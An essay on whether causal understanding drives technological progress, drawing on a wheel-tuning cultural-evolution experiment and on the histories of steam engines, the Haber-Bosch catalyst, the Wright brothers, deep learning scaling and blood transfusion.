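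To measure how much understanding contributes, experimenters have to compare people who can use it with people who cannot. Better tests of understanding would not be enough. Understanding might rise merely because people are handling better wheels, or it might stay constant and still help at every step.

### Removing anything to understand

Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex made this comparison in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*. They recruited 900 people online, 450 for each of two experiments. Each experiment had three conditions, with 30 chains of five people per condition. As in Lille, everyone had five tries and could see the previous person's last two settings and the results.

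In the first condition, people adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. In the second, they saw only four sliders and nobody mentioned a wheel, but each setting gave the same payoff as the corresponding wheel. People could learn which changes raised the payoff, but they could not draw on what they knew about rolling objects. In the third condition, they saw the same sliders, but the computer had shuffled the payoffs at random among the settings. Each setting kept its payoff for the whole chain, so people could return to a good one, but they could not use its payoff to predict any other setting's. Reasoning about the settings could not help, so a chain could improve only by keeping good settings that people found by chance.

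Each try earned between 0 and 40 pence. The table gives the estimated effects in pence per try, each with the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true effect, according to the statistical model.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per generation: wheel | 1.23 (0.50 to 1.95) | 0.74 (0.13 to 1.39) |
| Gain per generation: sliders, same payoffs as wheel | 1.61 (0.85 to 2.36) | 1.01 (0.42 to 1.63) |
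| Gain per generation: sliders, shuffled payoffs | 1.29 (0.60 to 1.98) | 0.97 (0.51 to 1.43) |
| Advantage of unshuffled over shuffled sliders | 10.95 (6.93 to 14.87) | 3.86 (1.83 to 5.95) |
| Advantage of wheel over unshuffled sliders | 1.05 (−1.73 to 3.85) | 0.43 (−1.79 to 2.60) |

Payoffs rose over the generations in every condition, including the one where there was nothing to understand. This was to be expected, since the best of a growing number of random draws tends to improve. But this kind of progress soon slows down. If every try is an independent draw, the chance that the nth beats all the earlier ones is at most 1/n, which is one in five on the first person's last try and one in 25 at the end of the chain.

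In the first experiment, people with unshuffled payoffs earned about 11 pence more per try than people with shuffled ones. They were ahead from the beginning, although Saral and colleagues had expected the two groups to start level and the unshuffled group to pull ahead later. The first people in the unshuffled chains already earned more than twice the average payoff across all the settings.

The cause was a liking for symmetry. In all three conditions, people's early tries were often balanced, with opposite weights or sliders at equal distances from the centre. Only 144 of the 20,736 settings are balanced, but balanced wheels always rolled and earned an average of 22.6 pence, compared with 8.4 pence for unbalanced wheels, which rolled only 32% of the time. Shuffling the payoffs removed this advantage. People who moved sliders without knowing about the wheel may therefore have earned more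 simply because they liked even patterns.

In the second experiment, Saral and colleagues made the right-hand weight twice as heavy as the others and asked for the slowest wheel that would still roll down the track. Balanced wheels now earned little or nothing. The early lead disappeared, and the advantage of unshuffled payoffs fell to about 4 pence. Shuffled chains gained 0.97 pence per generation, so at that rate they would need about four more generations to make up the difference.

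Most of this advantage arose in the first three generations, after which progress levelled off. The slowest wheels differ only slightly from wheels that do not move at all, which earned nothing. People had a fair idea of which way to change the wheels but did not know exactly how far to go.

Reasoning about causes probably accounts for only part of the 4 pence. With unshuffled payoffs, similar settings tend to earn similar amounts, so someone who moves a slider, sees the payoff rise and moves it again in the same direction will do well without knowing why. A simple computer program could do the same. The 4 pence therefore measures how much people gained from the pattern in the payoffs, whether or not they understood it.

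The comparison between the wheel and the unshuffled sliders is closer to a test of understanding, because only the people with the wheel could use their knowledge of physics. They made better first guesses, tending to place the centre of mass up and towards the downhill side for a fast wheel, and up and towards the other side for a slow one. But by the last try, people with the sliders had reached much the same regions by following the payoffs. The wheel group earned no more overall, although the estimate for the second experiment is imprecise enough to allow an advantage of up to 2.6 pence.

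The manuscript is undated but cites work from 2025. It thanks an editor and two anonymous reviewers, so it has evidently been peer reviewed, but it does not name a journal and does not seem to have been published in one yet.

### Hadza bows

Bows are a harder problem than the wheel. Saral and colleagues give the example of a bow maker who adjusts the string to make arrows fly faster but finds that the bow also vibrates more, which makes it worse overall. Harris, Boyd and Wood (*Current Biology*, 2021) interviewed bow makers among the Hadza, who live by hunting and gathering in northern Tanzania. They concluded that the makers have a limited understanding of how the relevant features of a bow affect its efficiency. A commentary in the same journal, *Cultural evolution* (2021), takes this as evidence that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding.

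A maker who lacks a complete understanding of a bow may still understand some of its features, which is much the same position Hoffmann was in with aspirin. Interviews may also miss knowledge that people use but cannot put into words, although understanding in the sense used here requires being able to say why something works. Today's makers also inherited a good design, so we cannot infer from what they know how much the people who first improved it understood. The study does show that people can keep making and using an effective weapon without a full explanation of it, even when they depend on it for food.

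### From four sliders to modern research

Understanding helps little with a wheel that has only four adjustable weights, because a person trying one arrangement a minute could test all 20,736 in just over two weeks. With ten weights, it would take about 118,000 years. Nobody would test every arrangement, because people can follow patterns in the results, but knowing which features to ignore saves far more time when there are many of them.

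Boyd draws the opposite conclusion from complexity, telling Scientific American that the advantage of learning from others grows as the task gets more complicated. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports an earlier experiment in which people made virtual objects on a computer, which involved building tools to make other tools. Groups produced more complex objects than anyone could produce alone in the same time. But reasoning also played an important part in producing innovations. A complicated problem may well make both learning from others and understanding more valuable, and the wheel is too simple to show which gains more.

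The wheel also gave every participant an accurate result in about half a minute, and in the online experiments the same setting always earned the same amount. Derex and colleagues point out that most real technologies give less consistent results. A doctor who tries two treatments on five patients each may prefer the worse one by chance and recommend it to others. Keeping what works is a good method only when people can tell what works, which Spescha considers the decisive condition for progress.

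Failure also cost little, at most 40 pence for an online participant whose wheel would not roll. Even so, progress levelled off in the second experiment once the best settings were close to settings that failed. When a failure could injure a patient or wreck a factory, researchers cannot make 25 attempts and keep the best. They need a way to rule out dangerous attempts beforehand, such as the animal tests Fleming ran on penicillin.

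Participants also started with a finished wheel that someone else had invented, and they were told which parts they could adjust, whereas researchers often have to find out what there is to adjust. Saral and colleagues suggest extending their method to tasks in which people create new technologies, since these may require reasoning that fine-tuning does not. The participants had little chance to reason in any case. In Lille they spent about twenty minutes on the task and earned most of their money for the speed of their wheels. They could not look anything up, and with only five tries they had little reason to use one on a slow wheel to learn from it. Researchers have years for this kind of work. Mokyr predicts that improvement eventually stops without a wider base of knowledge, but over much longer periods than a chain of 25 tries can test.

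## Technologies that advanced before they were explained

Steam engines allow a longer test of Mokyr's prediction than the wheel does. Engineers improved them for more than a century before anyone knew how much work an engine can get from a given amount of heat. The ammonia industry, powered flight and artificial neural networks also advanced before there were theories to explain them. In all four cases, however, people understood part of what they were doing.

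### Steam power

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, built an engine that pumped water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed it. This left a partial vacuum, so the atmosphere pushed the piston down, and a rocking beam turned that movement into an upward pull on the pump rods. Natural philosophers had studied atmospheric pressure since the 1640s, and in 1690 Denis Papin had published a description of a piston that worked in much the same way. But nobody knew what heat was, or how much of it an engine needed.

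Engineers later compared engines by their duty, the number of pounds of water an engine could raise one foot per bushel of coal. Several of these figures come from William Pole's *A treatise on the Cornish pumping engine* (1844).

| Engines | Duty (millions) |
|---|---|
| 15 Newcomen engines near Newcastle, 1769 | 5.6 on average |
| Two Newcomen engines at Poldice, Cornwall, 1778 | 7.0 |
| John Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.5 |
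| 17 Watt engines in Cornwall, 1793 | 19.6 on average |
| 21 Watt engines in Cornwall, 1798 | 15.8 on average |
| Austen's engine at Fowey Consols, Cornwall, trial in 1835 | 125 |

Small differences in duty mean little, because a bushel measures volume and the Welsh coal that Cornish mines burned weighed about 12% more per bushel than Newcastle coal. Even an engine with a duty of 20 million converts only about 3% of the coal's energy into useful work.

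Smeaton, a civil engineer, improved Newcomen's steam engine by building a small experimental one and changing one part at a time. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) describes the large engine Smeaton built at Chacewater, Cornwall, in 1775. It produced 72 horsepower, against 60 for the two engines it replaced, and burned about 60% as much coal. But changing the proportions could not fix the main fault of Newcomen's design. The cylinder had to be hot when the steam came in and cold when the steam condensed, so every stroke wasted heat rewarming the metal. By modern values, reheating 100 pounds of iron by 100 °F takes as much heat as turning just over a pound of boiling water into steam, and that steam would fill about 30 cubic feet.

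In 1763 a professor at the college in Glasgow asked James Watt, who made instruments for the college, to repair a model Newcomen engine that kept stopping after a few strokes. The model's cylinder was very thick for its size, so it wasted even more heat than a full-size one, and each stroke used several times the steam that the cylinder could hold. Watt tried injecting just enough water to condense the steam without cooling the metal much, which saved steam but left the engine weak. The chemist William Cullen had shown in the 1750s that water boils at a lower temperature in a vacuum, and Watt realised that water in the hot cylinder was boiling again and spoiling the vacuum. In 1765 he thought of letting the steam escape into a separate vessel, the condenser, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot.

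People have long disputed whether Watt owed this idea to science. Joseph Black, a professor at Glasgow, had recently discovered latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it turns into steam without getting any hotter. Black later wrote that his discovery had given Watt the suggestion. John Robison, who edited Black's lectures, called Watt a pupil of Black and supposed that Watt credited the improvements to Black's teaching. In *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*, Watt rejected all of this and added that he had been too busy to attend any lectures at the college. He had gone to Black because, in his own experiments, a little steam had heated a surprising amount of cold water. Black's answer helped him calculate how much water an engine needed, but Watt wrote that it "did not lead to the improvements I afterwards made in the engine".

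*James Watt, Instrument Maker* gives the science of heat more credit, stating that Watt understood the engine's basic inefficiency once he had learned about latent heat. According to the magazine Distillations, Watt made his improvements first and then told Black about them, and the two men saw that the engine supported the theory of latent heat.

Watt's testimony may be unreliable, because he wrote it about fifty years after the events, when Black and Robison were dead, and he had a reputation as an original inventor to protect. But the physics supports his account. The heat wasted in each stroke equals the metal's mass times its specific heat times its change in temperature. This calculation does not involve latent heat, so someone who had never heard of latent heat could still work out that the cylinder should stay hot.

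Watt understood why Newcomen's engine wasted fuel, and that understanding led him to the separate condenser. He had measured the heat capacities of iron, copper and wood, the volume of steam compared with water, and the pressure of steam at different temperatures. By his own account, the condenser also depended on a recent laboratory finding that water boils below 100 °C in a vacuum. He solved the problem without a theory of how heat produces work.

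Watt then needed money and a well-made cylinder. His first backer went bankrupt in 1773, and the first full-sized engines ran only in 1776, two years after the ironmaster John Wilkinson developed a machine that could bore cylinders accurately. The size of the eventual gain depends on which engines Watt's are compared with. According to Pole, they nearly tripled the duty of the old Cornish engines. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mines for the coal saved relative to those old engines, a standard that Pole notes left out Smeaton's improvement of 40 to 50%. Smeaton himself concluded that Watt's engines did about twice as well as his own.

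The next large gain came from Cornwall, where mines had to import their coal by sea. Engineers there raised the pressure of the steam and shut it off partway through the stroke, letting the steam already in the cylinder expand and push the piston the rest of the way. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* attributes their success largely to shared measurements. From 1811 mine owners paid for a monthly report, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which listed the design and duty of the pumping engines in the county. Engineers could see which designs did best and copy them, and they mostly stopped taking out patents. Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4% before 1813 to 0.9% over the next forty years, while its engines were improving fastest.

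No theory of the time could explain these results, and one seemed to rule them out. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer used the caloric theory, which held that heat is a fluid that cannot be created or destroyed, to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. He concluded that the Cornish figures must be exaggerated. Engineers in Lancashire were equally doubtful and kept to Watt's low-pressure engines until the late 1840s, though cheap coal also gave them less reason to change. Palmer's case still shows that a mistaken theory can slow the adoption of a better engine.

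The right explanation had been in print since 1824, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* by the French engineer Sadi Carnot. Carnot complained that people were still trying to improve steam engines "almost by chance", and asked whether there was any limit to the work that heat can do. An engine does work by taking heat from a furnace and passing it to something cold. An ideal engine could also run backwards, using the same amount of work to carry the same heat back to the furnace. If another engine got more work from that heat, it could drive the ideal engine in reverse, returning all the heat to the furnace with some work left over. Together they would be a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible, so no engine can get more work from the same heat than the ideal one, whatever fluid it uses.

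Carnot relied on the same caloric theory as Palmer and still reached a correct conclusion. He also depended on a process that is in perfect balance and yet moves, which Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, calls internally contradictory. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, and Rudolf Clausius repaired the argument around 1850. In its modern form, the largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work is

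1 − T_cold/T_hot,

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C this is 16%. For steam at 150 °C, which has a much higher pressure, it is 26%. The Cornish engineers had been raising this ceiling without knowing that it existed.

Thermodynamics did little for the Cornish engine, whose improvement ran into diminishing returns after about 1846, but it did more for new kinds of machine. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's ideal when he designed his engine in the 1890s. He had to give up parts of the plan, but his 1897 engine turned about a quarter of its fuel's energy into work. This is roughly the pattern Mokyr predicts, in which a technology with a narrow base of knowledge improves for a long time and then slows, and a wider base allows a fresh start. But Cornish mining declined in the second half of the nineteenth century, which would have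 discouraged further investment in pumps whatever engineers understood.

### The ammonia catalyst

Farmers need nitrogen in a form that plants can use, and in the early twentieth century chemists were trying to make it by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃.

The double arrow means that ammonia also breaks up again, and the reaction appears to stop when ammonia forms and breaks up at the same rate. Chemists could calculate this balance well before they could explain any catalyst. Four molecules of gas become two, so high pressure favours ammonia. The reaction also gives off heat, so high temperature works against it. In his 1920 Nobel lecture, the German chemist Fritz Haber said that at 600 °C the balanced mixture contains 0.05% ammonia at ordinary atmospheric pressure and about 8% at 200 atmospheres. At 200 °C and the same pressure it would contain about 86%,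 but nothing known at the time made the gases react fast enough at that temperature.

The calculation therefore showed that the process needed a catalyst that worked quickly at 500 or 600 °C under great pressure, but not which substance would work. In July 1909 Haber showed chemists from the firm BASF an apparatus that made about 80 grams of ammonia an hour using osmium as the catalyst. But the world's stock of osmium was perhaps a hundred kilograms, and Haber's alternative, uranium, stopped working when exposed to traces of water or oxygen.

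Alwin Mittasch took charge of BASF's search for an ammonia catalyst. His colleague Georg Stern designed small high-pressure reactors with exchangeable cartridges, each holding about two grams of catalyst, so that assistants could run many tests side by side. Everyone who had tried iron had got poor results, but late in 1909 a sample of magnetite, an iron ore from Gällivare in Sweden, worked remarkably well. Mittasch suspected that impurities made the difference. His staff added them to pure iron, one at a time and in combination, and settled on iron with small amounts of alumina and potassium compounds. By early 1912 they had run about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 substances, and they continued for years without finding anything much better for industrial use. In September 1913 BASF opened a plant at Oppau, designed to make about 30 tonnes of ammonia a day.

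Mittasch suspected that a mixture would make a good catalyst, but he could not explain what the alumina or the potassium did. He could still test which mixtures worked, because an assistant only had to measure how much ammonia each one produced.

The reactor was a different kind of problem, partly because testing 2,500 alternatives was impractical if a full-sized reactor burst every few days. The first large steel tubes burst after about 80 hours. Carl Bosch, who led the project and had trained in metallurgy, examined the steel and found that hydrogen had entered it and removed the carbon that made it strong. This explanation led directly to the remedy. He lined the tubes with soft iron, which contains little carbon to lose, and drilled small holes in the outer steel so that any hydrogen that got through the lining could escape.

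Explaining the catalyst took decades. In the 1930s Paul Emmett and Stephen Brunauer, working for the American government, found that iron takes up nitrogen at about the same slow rate as ammonia forms, which suggested that this step limits the speed of the reaction. From the 1970s Gerhard Ertl used clean single crystals of iron in a vacuum to follow the reaction on the surface. The iron splits each nitrogen molecule into two atoms, which then pick up hydrogen atoms one at a time. Potassium speeds up the splitting, while alumina keeps the tiny iron crystals from fusing and losing surface area. Ertl received the Nobel Prize in 2007 for his work on surfaces.

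By then most of the world's ammonia plants had been using close relatives of Mittasch's catalyst for more than ninety years. They used roughly a quarter of the energy per tonne that Oppau did, but most of the saving came from using natural gas instead of coke, improving the compressors and reusing waste heat. The explanation has been more useful in the search for different catalysts. A good catalyst must bind nitrogen strongly enough to split it but weakly enough to release the product. Jacobsen, Nørskov and colleagues reasoned in 2001 that molybdenum binds nitrogen too strongly and cobalt too weakly, so a compound of the two should fall in between. The compound was more active than either metal alone and, under some conditions, more active than iron. Industry has still largely stayed with iron, so not understanding the surface chemistry cannot have held it back much.

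### Powered flight

When Wilbur and Orville Wright began designing gliders in 1899, they calculated lift from a formula that other experimenters also used:

L = k × S × V² × C.

L is the lift in pounds, S the area of the wings in square feet, V the speed of the air in miles an hour, and C a number that depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the wind. The brothers took C from a table by Otto Lilienthal, a German who had made about two thousand glides before a crash killed him in 1896. They used 0.005 for k, which expresses the pressure of moving air. This figure went back to a 1759 paper on windmills and waterwheels by Smeaton, the engineer who improved Newcomen's engine.

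The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They had used a value of 0.005 for the Smeaton coefficient, which relates air pressure to speed. The true value is about 0.0033, so this error alone would have reduced the lift to about two thirds of what they expected. The rest of the shortfall came mostly from applying Lilienthal's table of lift measurements to a wing that was shorter and broader than his and had a different curve.

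In the autumn of 1901 the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end. Inside it, a balance made from hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes compared the lift on a small model wing with the push of the wind on flat plates. Because the same wind acted on both, the brothers could find the lift coefficient, C, without knowing the air-pressure coefficient, k, or the exact speed of the air. In about two months they tried up to 200 wing shapes and measured nearly 50 of them carefully at a range of angles. Lilienthal, by comparison, had spent about five hours in the air in five years of gliding.

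The tests showed that a long narrow wing gives more lift for its drag than a short broad one of the same area. The wings of the 1901 glider were about three times as long as they were wide, and those of the 1902 glider about six times. The brothers made between 700 and 1,000 glides with the 1902 machine that year. They also treated the propeller as a wing that moves in a circle, so the same tables helped them design one that turned about three quarters of the engine's power into thrust. On 17 December 1903 they flew 852 feet in 59 seconds, and in October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles.

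Spescha, drawing on the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti, describes how the early French builders, by contrast, did little systematic research. They built many types of machine and tested them by trying to fly. In November 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont made the best flight in Europe up to then, covering 220 metres. The Wrights' wind tunnel was probably not the only reason for their lead. They had also worked out that a pilot must bank the machine to turn it, and that twisting the wings to do so drags one side back, which the rudder has to correct. They understood this in the full sense used here, since they could explain why their glider swung the wrong way and what would stop it.

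No such explanation existed for lift itself. Martin Kutta in 1902 and Nikolai Joukowski in 1906 derived it mathematically from the circulation of air around the wing, meaning that the air flows faster over the top than underneath. Neither influenced the Wrights. In 1918 and 1919 Ludwig Prandtl published a theory of wings of limited length. It gives the smallest possible drag that comes from producing lift as proportional to

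C_L² / (π × A),

where C_L is the modern version of the Wrights' C and A is the ratio of the wing's length to its depth. Doubling that ratio from three to six halves this part of the drag at the same C_L. The Wrights had found by measurement that longer wings were better. Designers who had Prandtl's formula could calculate the benefit for a wing that nobody had built.

The Wrights' tables met half of the definition of understanding, because anyone who had them could accurately predict how a different wing would perform if its shape was like those tested in the tunnel. But the tables did not contain the reason why a wing lifts, and without it nobody could tell how far the results would apply to other conditions. Thin, sharply curved wings do best in small, slow tunnels. Many designers concluded that thin wings were best at full size too, and built them with many struts and wires to keep them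 from bending. But air flows differently around a large, fast wing, and it was not until about 1917 that Prandtl's group in Göttingen showed in a bigger tunnel that thick wings could match thin ones. Thick wings have room for strong beams inside, so they need far less bracing.

Vincenti has argued, as Nuvolari notes, that engineers collect data systematically to get around a missing theory, as they did in the Cornish engine reports. This works for modest changes to a machine they have already measured. It is less reliable for large changes, and engineers may have no way of knowing whether a change is modest or large.

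### Deep learning

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or the start of a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, to reduce errors. The calculus behind each adjustment was familiar by 1986. In 2012 a network called AlexNet identified the objects in a standard set of photographs with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival method, and large networks soon dominated the field.

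Researchers could not explain why neural networks did so well on examples outside their training data. In 2017, Zhang, Bengio, Hardt, Recht and Vinyals showed how little the existing theory helped. They trained standard image networks on photographs with randomly chosen labels, and the networks learned the labels perfectly. When the labels are correct, such networks do learn patterns that apply to new photographs, even though they could memorise the training examples instead.

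In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said at machine learning's main conference that the field had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had discovered useful things, including ways of making glass and medicines. But he objected that researchers relied on techniques whose effects they could not explain, at a time when machine learning systems were entering health care and public life. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that inventions have nearly always come before the theories that explain them, citing the steam engine and the aeroplane among other examples.

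The claim that technologies advance before they are explained is only partly right as history. Newcomen's engine came after the science of atmospheric pressure, and the Wrights stopped building and started measuring when their formula failed. Rahimi was asking for simple experiments that isolate one effect at a time, much like the Wrights' wind tunnel tests. One of his examples was batch normalisation, which speeds up the training of neural networks by rescaling the numbers that pass between layers. Its inventors thought it worked by keeping each layer's inputs from shifting as the other layers changed. In 2018, when thousands of researchers were already using the method, Santurkar, Tsipras, Ilyas and Madry reintroduced the shifts by adding random noise. The networks still trained about as well, so the inventors' explanation was mistaken.

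Machine learning researchers have also found regularities that let them predict results without explaining them. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported in 2020 that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, follows a power law in the amount of computation used in training. The exponent is about −0.05, so ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%. In 2023 OpenAI stated that it had predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Theorists have proposed explanations for the shape of this curve but have not agreed on one.

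The scaling laws, like the small wind tunnels, were misleading about larger sizes. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most extra computing power on bigger models and relatively little on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the work in 2022 with better-tuned training runs and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, with about the same computing power as DeepMind had used for its earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion, but on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of examination questions, compared with 60% for Gopher.

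Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated that the computing power used to train notable AI models had doubled about every six months since 2010. The models' capabilities grew too. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index with arbitrary units. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8 on this index, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167.

Language models improved through better ideas as well as more computing power. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of such savings, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) removed individual innovations from small models and reviewed published results for others. These innovations accounted for less than a 100-fold gain, against an estimated total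 of 22,000-fold. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing older recurrent networks with the transformer, a 2017 design whose advantage increases with scale. Because that gain depends on scale, the contributions of ideas and computing power cannot be neatly separated.

Some of these ideas came from understanding. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter explained why recurrent networks, which read a text one step at a time, failed to learn connections between distant words. The training signal passes back through every step and shrinks each time. If each step keeps 90% of it, less than 0.003% is left after a hundred steps. He and Jürgen Schmidhuber then designed a network with a path that carried the signal without shrinking it, and this design became the standard for language until the transformer. The transformer's designers also had a clear reason for their main change. A network that handles all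 the words at once makes far better use of parallel computer chips.

Other improvements came without an explanation. In 2020, Noam Shazeer tested several variants of one part of the transformer, found that some did better, and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Many leading models have since adopted one of these variants. Theory has had practical successes too. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out mathematically how a network's settings should change as it gets wider, so that engineers can tune a small model and transfer the settings to a large one. They reported in 2022 that this improved on the published results of a model with 6.7 billion weights, and that the tuning took only 7% as much compute as a full training run.

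### Whether fast testing explains all four

Spescha's account of testing might cover all of these cases. He thinks tests must be fast, low in cost and run in parallel, and their results must be true, stable and detailed. A strength in one of these six properties can only partly make up for a weakness in another. Technology has the further advantage that people who thought a machine was impossible have to concede once it works.

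The ammonia catalyst fits this best. Mittasch's tests had all six properties, and within a few years he found a catalyst that theorists could not have designed for most of a century. Steam engines fit in a different way, because their progress sped up as testing improved. For decades after 1712, progress was slow. Testing a new design meant building a large, expensive machine, and nobody measured performance in a standard way. Improvement sped up when Smeaton built a small engine for experiments, and again when Cornish engineers had comparable performance figures every month. This is better evidence for Spescha than a comparison between physics and sociology, because the field stayed the same.

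However, a working machine did not always convince skeptics. Cornish engines ran day and night for years while engineers elsewhere refused to believe the reports of their coal consumption. Anyone could see that an engine pumped water, but its coal use had to be measured, and people can doubt a measurement that conflicts with their theory.

Watt is harder for Spescha to explain. Smeaton tested more systematically than Watt and got perhaps 50% more out of Newcomen's design, but Watt doubled Smeaton's result by working out what was wrong with the design. Further tests on the proportions of a one-cylinder engine would never have produced Watt's separate condenser. Spescha could correctly answer that Watt's idea was also a trial, since he allows a trial to be as well informed as one likes. But then his theory describes how people find out whether an idea is good without explaining where good ideas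 come from, and in Watt's case the idea was the scarce input.

All four fields also depended on small-scale tests. Smeaton and Watt used model engines, Mittasch used two-gram cartridges, the Wrights used a wind tunnel, and AI firms train small networks before large ones. Spescha writes of "vicarious" trials, such as wind tunnels and simulations, which let engineers try many designs before they build one. These trials are useful only if their results hold at full size. Mittasch's cartridges were a good guide to the catalyst but did not show that the reactor would burst. The Wrights' tunnel was good enough for their own aeroplane, but others made mistakes by relying too heavily on small tunnels. Either experience at full size or an explanation can show where a small test stops being reliable, and an explanation can do so before anyone builds the large version. Understanding therefore also helps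 fast testing, because it widens the range over which a small test is worth running.

Spescha also believes that a working technology is good evidence for the theory behind it, because the technology would not work if the theory were false. Batch normalisation is a clear counterexample, since it works even though the explanation for it was false. His claim is safer if it applies only after people have varied the technology in many ways, as he suggests elsewhere, because Santurkar and colleagues exposed the false explanation through that kind of experiment. But nobody has to vary a technology that already works, and Mittasch's catalyst was used for decades before anyone could explain what the potassium did.

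These four cases are all successes, so they cannot show how often fast testing fails. They do suggest that deep learning will slow down if its experiments become too expensive to repeat, as Spescha expects of any field. The largest training runs already cost far too much for anyone to run thousands of them, as Mittasch did with his experiments. Firms can avoid this problem as long as small models reliably predict how large ones will perform. Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict because they make different assumptions about this. Computing power is a bottleneck in their estimates only if experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest models.

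## Fields that waited for an explanation, and fields that waited for something else

Steam engines and aeroplanes improved while nobody could fully explain them, but some other fields stalled. Doctors largely gave up blood transfusion in the late nineteenth century. Scurvy came back on polar expeditions that carried the standard remedy. A physicist found in 1874 that some crystals pass current more easily in one direction than the other, but it took more than seventy years for anyone to make a crystal amplify a signal. A lack of understanding appears to have been the limit in all three cases. Physicists also waited a century to detect gravitational waves, and biologists waited half a century to predict the shapes of proteins, but mostly for other reasons.

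### Blood transfusion

In December 1818 James Blundell, a London obstetrician who had watched women bleed to death after childbirth, gave a dying man the first recorded transfusion of human blood. Learoyd (2012), in *The History of Blood Transfusion Prior to the 20th Century*, counts ten transfusions by Blundell and his colleagues up to 1829, of which at most four succeeded. A review published in 1849 listed 48 transfusions and 18 deaths. Most of these patients were already in great danger, so nobody could tell how many deaths the transfusions had caused. The reviewer thought the greatest danger was air getting into the veins.

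Some of Blundell's patients had fever, back pain and dark urine after their transfusions. In the 1870s Emil Ponfick found that the dark colour came from broken-up donor red blood cells, and Leonard Landois showed that human serum, the clear fluid that remains once blood has clotted, destroys the red cells of sheep. Doctors then stopped transfusing lamb's blood, which some had preferred. But human blood still killed some patients, and nobody could predict which ones. Landsteiner (1930) recalled in *On individual differences in human blood* that doctors had thought it obvious that serum does nothing to cells from its own species.

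Karl Landsteiner tested this assumption in Vienna in 1900 by mixing serum and red cells from different people. In many mixtures, the cells clumped. Red cells can carry a substance called A, another called B, both or neither, and a person's serum contains antibodies against whichever of the two their cells lack. People in group O have neither substance, so their serum attacks the cells of every other group.

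This explains why transfusion had seemed so unpredictable. Hektoen (1912), in *Immunity with Reference to Some of Its Relations to Surgery*, put about 50% of people in the group now called O, 30% and 18% in A and B, and 2% in AB. If doctors chose donors at random from such a population, the patient's serum would attack the donor's cells in about 37% of transfusions:

0.50 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.18 × 0.32 ≈ 0.37.

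The three terms cover patients in groups O, A and B. Patients in group AB have neither antibody. Even a mismatch often did no obvious harm. Hektoen thought this was partly because there was too little antibody for the number of cells. Doctors therefore saw a mixture of recoveries and disasters, and a donor's appearance would not have helped them predict which would follow.

The lag is good evidence that what was missing was an idea. Landois could have run Landsteiner's experiment in 1875 with the equipment he already had. Even without the theory of blood groups, a doctor could have made transfusion safer by mixing a little of the donor's blood with the patient's and seeing whether it clumped. But the accepted view of serum gave him no reason to check.

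The relaxation test points the other way. If ignorance of blood groups had been the main obstacle, transfusion should have revived soon after 1901. It did revive in the following decade, but *The New Era of Blood Transfusion* (1911) gives most of the credit to surgeons. Alexis Carrel had learned to sew a donor's artery to a patient's vein, so the blood touched nothing that would make it clot. George Crile of Cleveland, who did more than anyone to spread the operation, replaced the stitches with a small metal ring. According to Hektoen, Crile believed that mismatched blood was practically harmless. Farr (1979), in *Blood Group Serology*, quotes another surgeon, Bertram Bernheim, who transfused patients in every hospital in Boston in 1910 without anyone suggesting a blood test.

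The discovery of blood groups was complete, but doctors were slow to use it. Farr attributes some of this neglect to confusing names. Jan Jansky in 1907 and William Moss in 1910 each numbered the four groups from I to IV, but Jansky's I was Moss's IV, and his IV was Moss's I. A donor in Jansky's group I could give blood to almost anyone, while a donor in Moss's group I could safely give it only to others in the same group. Hospitals in different countries, and sometimes in different parts of the United States, used different systems.

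Clotting remained a problem because few surgeons could join blood vessels, and the donor had to lie beside the patient. Chemists had known since 1890 that blood needs calcium to clot. Citrate binds calcium, and in 1894 the pathologist Almroth Wright reported that salts of this kind could postpone clotting indefinitely. Wright had found the right substance through what he knew about calcium, but that knowledge also gave him a reason not to try it. As Learoyd notes, he doubted that doctors could use enough citrate in a patient without causing convulsions. Twenty years later, three people independently used citrate in transfusions. *L'épopée de la transfusion sanguine citratée* (Valdes Socin, 2021) dates Albert Hustin's announcement in Brussels to April 1914, Luis Agote's in Buenos Aires to that November and Richard Lewisohn's in New York to January 1915. Lewisohn needed only about a gram of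 citrate for half a litre of blood, which patients tolerated well.

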